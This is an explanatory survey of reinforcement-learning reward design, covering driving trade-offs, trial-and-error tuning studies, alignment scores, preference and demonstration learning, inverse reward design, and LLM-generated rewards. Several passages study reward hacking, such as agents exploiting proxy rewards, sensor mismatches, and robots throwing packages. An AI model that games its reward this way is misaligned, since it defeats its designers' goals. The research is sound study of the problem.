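It also matters who makes the choice. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a driving policy trained so that users can adjust its aggressiveness, comfort, speed and efficiency during a drive. Comfort mostly affects the passenger, but aggressiveness also affects cyclists and other drivers, who cannot change the setting. A manufacturer could let passengers choose among compromises that all meet the same safety limit, but someone would first have to set that limit.

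### Where the value judgement goes

The speed and safety example shows how much depends on the rule for comparing scores. The same three policies lead to five different choices.

| Designer's rule | Choice | Average speed and safety |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, speed weighted more | Always reckless | 10, 0 |
| Weighted sum, safety weighted more | Always timid | 0, 10 |
| Safety first, speed only to break ties | Always timid | 0, 10 |
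| Fastest with an average safety of at least 3 | Reckless on 70% of trips, timid on 30% | 7, 3 |
| Highest possible value for the lower of the two averages | Reckless and timid equally often | 5, 5 |
| Fastest with a safety of at least 3 on every trip | Always moderate | 4, 4 |

Each of these methods still requires a value judgement. With constraints, designers choose a threshold instead of a weight. With rulebooks, they choose a priority order, and with multi-objective learning, the judgement is postponed until someone picks a policy. The change is useful when people can make the new judgement more reliably. Legal noise limits and maximum axle loads work well as constraints because the numbers already exist, so nobody has to decide how many minutes a decibel is worth. A weight is better for comfort and travel time, because passengers will give up a little of one for a little more of the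 other.

A limit also implies a price, which is the value of the multiplier λ. Suppose a taxi company measures reward in dollars and limits the risk of death per trip, and λ settles at $50 million per death. At the margin, the company gives up $50 million in time and fuel for each death it prevents. The US Department of Transportation values preventing a death at $13.7 million. The company may have good reasons to be stricter than the government, but it can use this comparison to decide whether to keep its limit.

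## What happens when rewards are tuned by trial and error

Most designers choose the numbers for weights, limits and priorities by experiment. They write a reward, train an agent on it and watch what the agent does. If they dislike the behaviour, they adjust the reward and train again.

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners about the last reward they had designed, and 22 (92 per cent) had used trial and error. Eighteen had judged their rewards by watching the trained agent, while only two had scored example trajectories. All eight driving papers whose authors described their process to Knox and colleagues had also used trial and error. The designers started with a weighted sum of attributes, then changed the weights or attributes until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy.

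Each round of trial and error tests the reward and the algorithm together. A change to the reward that improves the driving may bring it closer to the designer's goal, or it may only suit the algorithm and amount of training used in that trial. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents, which would mean they haven't tested the reward under the conditions in which they finally use it.

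### A grid with food and water

Booth and colleagues studied these effects in Hungry Thirsty, a small game that Singh, Lewis and Barto introduced in 2009. The game takes place on a grid with food in one corner, water in another and walls that block some moves. At each of the game's 200 steps, an agent can move one cell, eat or drink. It can eat only at the food and only if it is not thirsty, and eating prevents hunger for one step. At every step, an agent that is not thirsty has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and it stays thirsty until it drinks.

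The true performance metric is the number of steps on which the agent is not hungry. The researchers know this metric exactly, so they can check any designed reward against it, which nobody can do for driving.

A reward in this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst: hungry and thirsty, only hungry, only thirsty, and neither. The true metric is [0, 0, 1, 1], in that order.

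### The best reward depends on the learner

In the first experiment, Booth and colleagues trained ten Q-learning agents on each of 5,196 rewards for 2,000 games. They ranked the rewards by the agents' true scores, summed over all of training. Then they changed one setting of the algorithm and ranked the rewards again.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the same order in both rankings minus the share in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The last column of the table converts τ into the share of pairs in the same order, ignoring ties.

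| Settings compared | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.8 | 0.07 | 53.5% |
| Discount factor 0.99 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 52% |
| Discount factor 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.12 | 56% |
| Learning rate 0.25 and 0.05 | 0.11 | 55.5% |

A designer who knew which of two rewards worked better at one setting could predict which worked better at the other setting only slightly more accurately than chance.

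Some of this disagreement is expected. Changing the discount factor changes the goal that a reward defines, so some rewards should move up or down the ranking. The learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the agent's estimates, does not affect the goal, yet τ was only 0.11 across learning rates. Chance differences between training runs also lower the correlations, and the paper does not report how well two repeats of the same setting agree.

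The researchers repeated the most extreme cases 1,000 times, so chance cannot explain them. With the reward [−1, −1, −1, 0.1], agents avoided hunger on about 47 steps per game at a discount factor of 0.8, but on only 6 at 0.99.

How well a reward worked also depended on the algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested 107 human-written rewards with Q-learning and three neural-network algorithms, PPO, A2C and DDQN. The correlations between algorithms ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. With the reward [−0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 1], DDQN agents spent an average of 46 steps per game without hunger, while A2C agents spent almost none. In 30 further runs the averages were 28 and 3, still a large gap. It probably shrank because the researchers had picked an extreme case.

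Booth and colleagues describe such rewards as overfitted, meaning that they beat some alternative reward in the conditions where the designer tested them but lose to it over a wider range of conditions. Overfitted rewards can mislead researchers who compare algorithms. If a team tunes its reward with a new component of the algorithm switched on, and performance drops when the component is switched off, the component may be useful, or the team may have fitted the reward to it.

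In *Combining Automated Optimisation of Hyperparameters and Reward Shape*, Dierkes, Hoos and colleagues (2024) found a similar dependence outside the grid, using Lunar Lander, a simulation of landing a spacecraft. They paired reward weights with algorithm settings, tried 100 values of each and averaged ten training runs for every combination. The best value of one often depended on the other, though more strongly for some pairs than for others. Tuning weights and settings together in four environments significantly improved on the baseline in two and gave competitive results in the other two.

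### Thirty experts design a reward

Booth and colleagues then asked 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning to train the best Hungry Thirsty agent they could in about an hour. Participants chose the reward, the algorithm and its settings, and could revise them as often as they liked. They knew the true metric, and the designers of the ten best agents received a $10 bonus. The first 12 participants struggled on a 6 by 6 grid, so the other 18 used a 4 by 4 grid.

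To separate bad rewards from bad learning, the researchers calculated the best policy for each submitted reward without training an agent. A reward passed if this policy scored as well on the true metric as the best possible policy, wherever the food and water were. Sixteen of the 30 rewards (53 per cent) failed. Most of the failures occurred when the food and water were far apart. Twenty-five rewards worked with them in neighbouring corners, but only 14 with them in opposite corners.

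Nearly all participants (97 per cent) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true metric alone. They tried an average of about four rewards each, and many submitted a worse reward than one they had already tried. Of the 22 who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked at least in the easy layouts, 15 had an earlier reward that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant abandoned a reward with which a DDQN agent spent 28 steps per game without hunger, and submitted one with which it spent almost none.

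Booth and colleagues count these 15 as cases of overfitting. The count is generous because it includes anyone whose final reward did worse than a discarded one under at least one of the three algorithms. When they compared averages over all three, 11 of 24 participants had overfitted. Neither test used the participants' own algorithms and settings, so the results show that people discarded rewards that worked better in other set-ups, but not that their final choice suited their own.

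### Why the agent keeps drinking

The researchers also recorded what people said as they worked. Most participants (83 per cent) chose rewards by judging how good it was to be in each state. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards would add up over time.

Participant P25 took the first approach and submitted [−1.0, 0.3, −0.35, 1.0]. P25 rated being neither hungry nor thirsty best, being both worst, and being only hungry better than being only thirsty. Preferring hunger to thirst seems reasonable because a thirsty agent cannot eat. But the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

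Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance on the small grid, and the agent has just drunk. The table shows a trip in which the agent reaches the food before becoming thirsty, then eats for ten steps, the average time until thirst returns.

| Part of the trip | Steps | Reward per step | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks to the food, only hungry | 9 | 0.3 | 2.7 |
| Eats, neither hungry nor thirsty | 9 | 1.0 | 9.0 |
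| Eats once more and becomes thirsty | 1 | −0.35 | −0.35 |
| Walks back, hungry and thirsty | 9 | −1.0 | −9.0 |
| Drinks, only hungry | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Whole trip | 29 | | 2.65 |

If the agent stays at the water for those 29 steps, it earns 29 × 0.3 = 8.7. If thirst can briefly return while it drinks, it still earns about 5.3. The trip in the table is lucky, because on 61 per cent of attempts the agent becomes thirsty before or just as it reaches the food. Under the true metric, the trip earns 10 and drinking earns nothing.

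Removing the 0.3 reward for being only hungry would not solve the problem. Drinking would then earn 0, but the trip would earn −0.35 because the penalty on the walk back outweighs the reward from all the eating. Another participant, P5, noticed this effect and said the penalty for being both hungry and thirsty was too large.

P23 warned that an agent might collect positive rewards at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward that encouraged this, [−0.05, 0.5, 0.5, 1.0]. When the food is nine steps away, a lucky trip earns 14.05, while drinking earns 14.5. The reward does work when the food and water are in neighbouring corners, so a designer who watched an agent only in that layout would not see the problem.

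The study is limited to one small game, Hungry Thirsty, and 29 of its 30 participants were students, seven of them undergraduates. An engineer with months to work on a reward would probably notice that an agent never leaves the water. But the participants had only four numbers to choose and knew the true metric, whereas designers of driving rewards have many more choices and no such metric to check them against.

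### Scoring a reward against a person's ranking

A designer can look for such mistakes before training by comparing how the reward and a person rank some trajectories. The ordering test does this for one pair at a time and gives a yes-or-no answer. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) turns this test into a graded score, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient.

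First, a person ranks a set of trajectories, or says which is better in some of the possible pairs. The designer then calculates each trajectory's return and counts four kinds of pair:

- P pairs that the reward and the person put in the same order;
- Q pairs that they put in opposite orders;
- X pairs that are tied only under the reward;
- Y pairs that are tied only for the person.

The coefficient is

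(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

This is a version of Kendall's τ that allows for ties.

For example, the five drives used earlier to illustrate the arrival and metre rewards, from the smooth direct trip down to the collision, form ten pairs. The reward of +1 for safe arrival puts six pairs in the right order and ties four, so it scores 6/√(10 × 6) = 0.77. The reward of +1 per metre gets five right, reverses four and ties one, so it scores 1/√(10 × 9) = 0.11. The coefficient measures only alignment, so the arrival reward's sparseness does not lower its score.

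The coefficient also weights every pair equally, however serious the mistake. Muslimani and colleagues apply it to Knox's example of a reward that ranks a policy with a 10 per cent crash rate above staying parked. With safe arrival and a certain crash included, there are six pairs to rank. The reward ranks five of them correctly and scores 0.67, although its one mistake would rule it out for a real car.

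A designer can multiply every reward by the same positive number without changing the coefficient. Adding potential-based shaping also leaves it unchanged, provided that the trajectories in each pair start from the same state or the same mix of states.

The result depends on which trajectories the person ranks. If the trajectories all show similar behaviour, the coefficient can miss mistakes that appear only in other behaviour, so Muslimani and colleagues collect varied examples from partly trained agents with different rewards. In Hungry Thirsty, scores from 12 trajectories agreed closely with scores from 1,200. Driving a car would probably require more trajectories, since a car can fail in many more ways.

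### Does the score help designers?

Muslimani and colleagues tested the coefficient with 11 practitioners, who repeatedly chose between two Hungry Thirsty rewards. Participants first saw 12 trajectories ranked by the true metric, though the ranking was presented as an expert's. They then chose with the rewards alone, with the coefficient added, and with both the coefficient and a chart of the two rankings. A choice was correct if agents trained on that reward did better on the true metric.

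| | Rewards alone | With coefficient | With coefficient and chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct choices | 65% | 93% | 95% |
| Workload, on a scale of 1 to 7 | 3.19 | 1.96 | 1.83 |
| Average time | 661 seconds | 334 seconds | 393 seconds |

The improvements in accuracy and workload were statistically significant, but the time savings were not. The times also exclude ranking the trajectories, which a real expert would have to do first. Three participants made no mistakes even without the coefficient.

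Choosing between two finished rewards is much easier than writing one. In January 2026, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* reported a harder test, in which 11 practitioners set all eight weights of a Lunar Lander reward. An expert had compared 148 pairs of video clips, and participants saw 15 of these pairs. After each change of weights, all 11 saw the new returns for both clips in each pair, and six also saw the coefficient. The researchers then trained agents on each final reward and measured how often the agents landed on the pad.

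| Group | Final coefficient | Landed on the pad | Adjustments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the score | 0.24 | 0% | 79 |
| Without the score | 0.41 | 0% | 54 |
| Without the score | 0.61 | 0% | 21 |
| Without the score | 0.64 | 99% | 86 |
| Without the score | 0.68 | 0% | 8 |
| With the score | 0.42 | 0% | 16 |
| With the score | 0.62 | 100% | 5 |
| With the score | 0.73 | 17% | 55 |
| With the score | 0.75 | 60% | 19 |
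| With the score | 0.76 | 100% | 80 |
| With the score | 0.81 | 99% | 89 |

On average, agents landed on the pad 63 per cent of the time with rewards from the group that saw the score, and 20 per cent with rewards from the other group. Participants who saw the score also reported a 30 per cent lower workload, but they made only slightly fewer adjustments, averaging 44 against 50. The groups were tiny, and the other group's 20 per cent came entirely from one successful reward.

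A high coefficient did not guarantee success. The reward that had a coefficient of 0.73 gave 1,000 points for a safe landing and nothing for anything else. It agreed well with the expert but gave a beginner little to learn from, and agents trained on it landed on the pad only 17 per cent of the time.

The rewards that scored 0.62 and 0.68 were nearly the same. Both gave 10 points for a safe landing and deducted 10 for a crash, but one produced perfect results and the other none. The one that failed penalised tilting more heavily and also deducted 0.1 points for each engine fired at each step. A lander that fired its main and side engines for 100 steps would lose 20 points, which equals the difference between landing safely and crashing. This may be why the reward failed, and if so, its designer made P25's mistake of overlooking how small amounts add up.

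A program can also adjust the weights to raise the coefficient. In the same paper, a program produced rewards by learning from the expert's 148 comparisons. Agents trained with those rewards landed on the pad 70 per cent of the time, about as often as agents trained with rewards from participants who saw the score. Agents trained with Lunar Lander's standard reward landed there 100 per cent of the time, so better weights existed.

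### When changing the reward is legitimate

Overfitting a reward to one training setup hardly matters if training has finished and the policy scores well on the true metric, because the company puts only the policy on the road. The team can't assume overfitting is harmless if it reuses the reward for longer training, another algorithm or another town, or if its only evidence of success is that the designer liked what they saw.

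Knox and colleagues accept two kinds of trial and error. In the first, designers learn more about what they want by watching the agent, and they change the reward only to reflect what they learned. For example, a team might add a comfort term after its passengers get carsick. In the second, designers tune a shaping reward that they wrote separately from the true reward. Shaping is part of the method for solving the problem, so adjusting it to suit the algorithm doesn't change the problem.

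Booth and colleagues similarly recommend writing two definitions of the reward, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting of the algorithm. They note that even Sutton and Barto, who advise that a reward should specify only what to achieve, give one of their textbook agents a bonus for trying actions it has not tried recently. With two definitions, the bonus would belong to the second, and researchers would still judge the agent by the first. Dierkes and colleagues work this way in Lunar Lander. Their program varies the reward weights but evaluates every trained agent by the same fixed objective, landing time, which the agent never receives as a reward.

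A designer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the change would still make sense if the car already drove perfectly. Passengers would want a smooth ride even from a perfect driver, so the comfort term belongs in the true reward. Cutting the collision penalty from 3,000 points to 100 to get an untrained car to move fails this test, so the lower penalty can only be temporary shaping.

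## Building rewards from stated aims, human choices and language models

A designer working by trial and error guesses the numbers in a reward and judges the result by watching the agent. Other methods replace part of this guesswork with a procedure, for which the designer supplies answers to questions, examples of good driving, a first draft of the reward, or a description of the task in ordinary language.

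### Asking which trip is better

The framework by Shi and Knox starts with objectives, turns them into measurable outcomes and uses a causal diagram to remove duplicates. The resulting reward depends heavily on that diagram, as their example of a causal loop shows. Trip time and collisions affect each other, but the algorithm needs a diagram without loops, so Shi and Knox keep only the arrow from trip time to collisions. If the designer drew no other cause of collisions, the algorithm would treat trip time as accounting for collisions and leave them out of the reward.

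Once the list of outcomes is settled, each one needs a weight. Shi and Knox find the weights by asking a person to choose between pairs of imaginary trips. Suppose the outcomes are minutes and hard brakes, and the score of a trip is

G = −(w₁ × minutes + w₂ × hard brakes).

If both weights lie between 0 and 1, each pair is a point in a square. Only the ratio k = w₂/w₁ affects the ranking of trips. This ratio is the number of extra minutes the passenger would accept to avoid one hard brake.

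In each question, the passenger chooses between a rough trip and a slower, smooth one. The designer sets the extra time so that either answer rules out half of the remaining area of the square. The passenger in the table has a true ratio of 2.5 and would therefore accept up to 7.5 extra minutes to avoid three hard brakes.

| Rough trip | Smooth trip | Choice | Range left for k |
|---|---|---|---|
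| 20 minutes, 3 hard brakes | 23 minutes | Smooth | Above 1 |
| 20 minutes, 3 hard brakes | 26 minutes | Smooth | Above 2 |
| 20 minutes, 3 hard brakes | 32 minutes | Rough | 2 to 4 |
| 20 minutes, 3 hard brakes | 28 minutes | Rough | 2 to 2.67 |

After ten questions the range is about 0.01 wide. With more outcomes, the square becomes a many-dimensional cube, and established algorithms find a central point for each cut to pass through. For n outcomes and an error tolerance of ε, the number of questions grows at most in proportion to n log(n/ε). The program can always make the required cut because it generates the trips instead of picking them from recordings.

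The choice of units affects how long this takes. Suppose the outcomes are hours of delay and deaths. At the US Department of Transportation's values of $21.80 an hour and $13.7 million a death, one death is as bad as about 628,000 hours of delay. The exchange rate in the questions starts at 1 and doubles each time, so the first 20 questions would all get the same answer, and the earliest would be absurd. Counting risk in millionths of a death would avoid both problems.

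The method assumes that people never answer wrongly. Suppose the passenger picks the rough trip by mistake in the first question, so the designer concludes that k is below 1. All later questions will fall within that range, and the passenger's correct answers will push the estimate up towards 1 without contradicting the mistake. Shi and Knox count it as an advantage that the answers can never conflict, but a conflict would also reveal a mistake, so it would be sensible to repeat a few early questions.

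The method also requires a linear reward, so no value of k is right if the third hard brake in a trip bothers a passenger more than the first. The paper proves its results about the algorithms but reports no experiments with agents or people, so it is unknown how well passengers can answer such questions.

The framework is promising for alignment but untested. It does little to make rewards more informative, because outcomes such as trip time may be known only at the end of a drive. If the agent learns too slowly, Shi and Knox suggest adding shaping terms based on variables earlier in the causal diagram, which for hard braking could be the distance to the car in front. Like any other shaping, these terms can change the goal.

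### Learning from comparisons

Real people contradict themselves and each other. The usual way to allow for this is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, which turns a difference in score into a probability:

P(A chosen over B) = exp(G(A)) / (exp(G(A)) + exp(G(B))).

If two trips have the same score, people choose each half the time. They choose a trip that scores one point more 73 per cent of the time, and one that scores three points more 95 per cent of the time. The designer collects many choices, and a program finds the reward that makes those choices most probable.

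Suppose 70 per cent of passengers prefer a smooth trip of 26 minutes to the rough one of 20 minutes, but only 40 per cent still prefer the smooth trip if it takes 29 minutes. The weights then have to satisfy

3w₂ − 6w₁ = ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85,

3w₂ − 9w₁ = ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.41.

The solution is w₁ = 0.42 and w₂ = 1.12, so a hard brake is as bad as about 2.7 minutes. A few mistaken answers would shift this estimate slightly instead of confining it to the wrong half of the square. But the formula treats every disagreement as random error around one shared reward. If some passengers get carsick and others don't, the 2.7-minute estimate may be wrong for both groups.

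The reward can come from a neural network instead of a weighted sum. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained such a network on people's comparisons of short clips. The network takes the states and actions in a clip and outputs a reward for each step, and the sum of those rewards replaces G in the formula. Developers of language models train their reward models in much the same way.

With a weighted sum, someone still has to choose the attributes. Shi and Knox note that earlier work on choosing good comparison questions assumed the attributes were known. A neural network is not given such a list, but it can only find attributes that its input contains. If the car has no sensor for jolts, the network cannot learn that passengers dislike them. It may also find the wrong attribute. If all the smooth trips in the data were on dry roads, a preference for smoothness and a preference for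 dry weather would explain the choices equally well.

### Learning from demonstrations

In inverse reinforcement learning, the designer supplies recordings of an expert, and a program searches for a reward under which the expert's behaviour scores well. A common version assumes that the expert produces each trajectory with a probability proportional to exp(G), where G is the trajectory's return. A demonstration then works like a comparison between the trajectory the expert produced and all the others the expert could have produced.

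Suppose a driver can choose only between the 20-minute rough trip and the 26-minute smooth one, and takes the smooth one 70 per cent of the time. These choices give the first of the two equations above but not the second. Any k above 2 fits them, so the designer needs demonstrations from situations with different trade-offs. The method also depends on the expert being good, because if a driver habitually brakes late, the program learns that late braking has some value.

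Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, object on practical grounds to learning rewards from either kind of data. Someone has to collect and check the data. Large reward models are slow to run in simulators that handle thousands of robots at once. When a trained agent misbehaves, an engineer can edit a line of reward code but cannot easily correct a neural network.

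Learned rewards can be dense, since a network can score every step, but they are not necessarily informative. To save human effort, some researchers use a vision-language model, which processes both images and text, to make the comparisons. Lee and colleagues think this feedback is often too sparse for fine control. Learned rewards can also fail to match the designer's goal, since choices between short clips can teach a program to value a means to that goal as an end in itself.

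### Treating the written reward as evidence

Even a reward that contains mistakes reveals something about what its designer wants. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose that an agent should treat the written reward as evidence about the true reward and interpret it in light of the situations the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice builds a robot that must reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. Her reward works well in tests on land with only dirt and grass. The robot then encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward has no sensible value for it. A robot that optimizes the reward as written may drive straight through the lava.

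The inference rests on one assumption: designers tend to write rewards that produce truly good behaviour in the training environment. As a formula,

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average true score of the behaviour that the written reward produces in training, and β expresses how competent the designer is. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward. The exact calculation is impractical because it has to consider every reward that Alice could have written. One approximation pretends that Alice gave β demonstrations of the training behaviour and applies inverse reinforcement learning to them.

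The training land had no lava, so a true reward that penalises lava heavily would have led to the same behaviour there as one that ignores it. Alice's reward is therefore no evidence about lava, but it is good evidence about dirt and grass, because a different preference between those would have produced different paths.

The robot still has to decide how to act given its uncertainty. Suppose it loses 1 point for each step. The direct route takes 4 steps, 2 of them onto lava, and the detour takes 8. The robot considers three equally likely values for a step onto lava, in addition to the 1-point penalty.

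| Value of a lava step | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | −24 | −8 |
| 0 | −4 | −8 |
| +10 | 16 | −8 |
| Average | −4 | −8 |
| Worst case | −24 | −8 |

The direct route still has a higher average reward than the detour, so a robot that maximised expected reward would drive through the lava despite its uncertainty. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route with the highest worst-case reward, which is the detour.

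Worst-case planning also needs a reference point, because adding a constant to an attribute can change which option has the best worst case. In initial tests, the best reference was the average attributes of the training behaviour, which makes the robot fall back on what it would have done in training.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method on small grid maps where 5 per cent of the cells were lava. Their robot avoided lava much more reliably than one that took the reward literally. It also coped with a form of reward hacking in which two terrain sensors had always given matching readings in training but gave conflicting readings for lava. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

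In a harder version, the robot received 50 raw measurements for each cell and had no attribute for lava. It still mostly avoided lava when the reward was a direct function of those measurements. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every cell as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes mistook lava for the target.

The same caution would keep the robot away from an unfamiliar pot of gold, and it might stop a car from driving in the first snow of winter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected the solution would be to ask the designer about such cases. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by choosing questions that reveal the most about the true reward.

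Another way to reduce the uncertainty is to collect more evidence at the start. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward for each training environment, such as a dry motorway or a snowy village, and each reward only has to work in its own environment. The program treats each reward as evidence about one true reward. The paper reports that this method was easier for designers and led to better performance overall.

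Inverse reward design improves alignment only in unfamiliar situations. It assumes the designer's reward is nearly right in familiar ones, so it would not correct a collision penalty that was too low throughout testing. The method also requires rewards that are linear in known attributes, and it does not make the written reward more informative. The 2017 experiments involved no human designers.

### Training against the worst plausible reward

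*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) applies similar caution during training. The method starts with a written reward, called the proxy, and a reference policy that already behaves acceptably. It assumes the proxy and the true reward have a correlation of r across the situations the reference policy visits. Many rewards meet this condition, and the method trains a policy to do as well as possible under whichever of them is worst for that policy.

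To state the result, rescale both rewards to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 under the reference policy. If a new policy has an average proxy reward of m, its true average is at least

r × m − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − m²).

Here χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the share of time they spend in each situation. If p is that share for the reference policy and q is the share for the new policy, χ² is the sum of q²/p over all situations, minus 1.

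Suppose a taxi's reference policy spends a quarter of its time in each of four districts. The proxy is +1 in districts A and B and −1 in C and D, and r is 0.6. The table compares two new policies.

| New policy | m | χ² | Guaranteed true average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half its time in A, half in B | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| All its time in A | 1 | 3 | −0.53 |

Both taxis earn the same proxy reward. But the proxy could be badly wrong about any one district and still have an overall correlation of 0.6. A taxi that spends all its time in A risks choosing a district where the proxy is badly wrong, while errors in A and B must offset each other for the correlation to hold.

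Liu and colleagues compared their max-min method with ORPO, an earlier method that maximises the proxy but penalises departures from the reference policy. They used five test environments where the proxy has known flaws. The table gives the average true reward in each environment's own units, and higher is better.

| Environment | Reference policy | ORPO | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −1,004 | −666 | −750 |
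| Pandemic response | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 |
| Language-model training | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 |

The max-min method beat the reference policy in all five environments but beat ORPO in only two. Liu and colleagues define reward hacking as doing worse than the reference policy, which ORPO did in the pandemic simulation. They also note that ORPO is usually tuned with the true reward, which a real designer would not have.

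The new method optimises for the worst case, where it did much better than ORPO. Its worst-case score was −1.7 against ORPO's −27.5 in glucose control, and −0.10 against −1.84 in language-model training. A variant that assumes the true reward is a weighted sum of known features also raised the true reward to −675 in the traffic task and −9.9 in the pandemic task.

The designer has to choose r, usually without being able to measure it, and a poor choice can make the agent perform much worse. In the tomato environment, the agent earned a true reward of 8.24 with r set to 0.4, but only 0.16 with r set to 0.7. The reference policy earned 5.96, so skipping the training would have been better than training with r set to 0.7. The guarantee also fails if the agent visits situations that the reference policy never visits, because the correlation doesn't cover them.

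### Rewards written by language models

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, had a language model do the trial and error that people usually do by hand. Their system, also called Eureka, works as follows:

1. GPT-4 reads a description of the task and the simulator's source code, without any existing reward, and writes 16 candidate rewards as Python code.
2. A reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy on each candidate that runs.
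3. The benchmark scores each policy with a fitness function F, such as the share of attempts that succeed.
4. GPT-4 receives the best candidate, with a summary of how F and each term of the reward changed during training, and writes 16 new ones.

Eureka repeats this for five rounds and keeps the best reward. For each task, Ma and colleagues ran the whole search five times, training up to 400 policies.

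They tested Eureka on 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged robots, drones and pairs of robotic hands. On 83 per cent of the tasks, its rewards beat those written by the researchers who had designed them. The average improvement was 52 per cent on a scale normalised to the human rewards. The training settings favoured the human rewards because the benchmarks' developers had tuned the settings for them. But Eureka had the advantage of selecting its rewards by the same F used in the comparison.

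When GPT-4 received only the values of F, without the summary of individual terms, the average score on one group of tasks fell by 28.6 per cent. F shows that a policy failed but not why, whereas a penalty that stays flat throughout training suggests that the agent never learned from that term.

Eureka also did better when it started from a human reward, even a poor one. Ma and colleagues suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are worse at combining them. This fits the Hungry Thirsty experiment, where the students overlooked how rewards add up over time.

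Later systems search for rewards more efficiently. *MLREF* reuses parts of earlier rewards instead of rewriting whole functions, and outperformed previous language-model methods by 25.2 per cent on locomotion and 6.6 per cent on manipulation. CARD saves training time by first running an automatic version of the ordering test, which checks whether a candidate reward ranks recorded successes above recorded failures.

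### What the search optimises

Eureka searches for the reward R that trains the policy with the highest score on F. F can be as sparse as a count of successes, while R can include any shaping that helps an untrained agent learn. This helps Eureka find informative rewards, because the search directly tests how well an agent learns from each one.

Whether the search finds a reward that matches the designer's goal depends on F. If the designer of the self-driving car used metres driven as F, the search would discard a reward that taught the car to stop at its destination and keep one that taught it to circle the roundabout for an hour. A stronger search would only find the circling policy sooner. The instructions to the language model can reinforce this problem. For example, the prompt in *RF-Agent* (2026) asks for a new reward with "a higher task score".

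Ma and colleagues acknowledge that F may not fully match what people want. In another experiment, a person watched a simulated humanoid learning to run and wrote comments for GPT-4 to use in revising the reward. The resulting humanoid ran a little slower than the one from the original search, but a large majority of 20 people who watched videos of both preferred it. Its gait was safer and more stable, qualities that F did not measure.

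The Reward Design Agent (RDA), by Lee and colleagues, automates this kind of feedback. A vision-language model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several rewards, each a weighted sum with terms for the subtasks. After a policy has been trained with each reward, GPT-5 examines recordings of the policies, scores every subtask from 0 to 1 and explains each score. RDA keeps the reward with the best average score, and GPT-5 uses the explanations to revise the subtasks and the reward code.

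In one task, a humanoid had to stand behind a package and push it to a target with its hands. Under an early policy, it delivered the package by leaning on it with its torso. GPT-5 detected the weak hand contact and multiplied the reward for moving the package by a measure of contact with both hands. With this product, the robot earns nothing for pushing unless both hands touch the package, whereas a weighted sum would have let it make up for poor contact by pushing faster.

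Lee and colleagues compared RDA with Eureka and with the benchmarks' human-written dense rewards on 12 tabletop tasks and 4 harder humanoid tasks. A second model, GPT-4.1, used videos to rate how well each policy followed the instruction, with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The success rates came from the benchmarks.

| Reward | Tabletop: instruction followed | Tabletop: success | Humanoid: instruction followed | Humanoid: success |
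|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.25 | 0.08 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | Slightly above 0.42 |
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |

On the tabletop tasks, agents trained directly on a sparse reward for success succeeded only 17 per cent of the time, so the generated rewards were far more informative. On the humanoid tasks, RDA's policies followed instructions better than Eureka's, which often succeeded in ways nobody had asked for, such as throwing the package to the target. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that RDA has a lower success rate than Eureka on some tasks.

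Tests with parts of the system removed suggest that the improvement came from the visual feedback. On two tasks, adding it to a version of Eureka raised the instruction score from 0.35 to 0.82. Splitting the instruction into subtasks added little to this score but raised success from 0.83 to 1.0. Success fell to 0.20 with one candidate per round instead of eight.

### When the judge cannot see the problem

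RDA replaces the benchmark's score with a model's evaluation, and errors in that evaluation can also affect the search. The evidence that RDA achieves better alignment also comes from a model's evaluation of videos. This model, GPT-4.1, is different from the one that guided the search, but both may miss the same things, and neither can evaluate what a video does not show.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested this more directly. It compared six published methods, including Eureka and RDA, giving each the same amount of policy training. Two of its authors then watched videos of the trained robots and rated whether each robot completed its task and whether it did so naturally. The table gives the correlation between their completion ratings and the benchmark scores.

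| Tasks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Robot arm moving objects | 0.78 |
| Standard simulated bodies | 0.57 |
| Robot assisting a patient | 0.36 |
| Humanoid robot | 0.26 |

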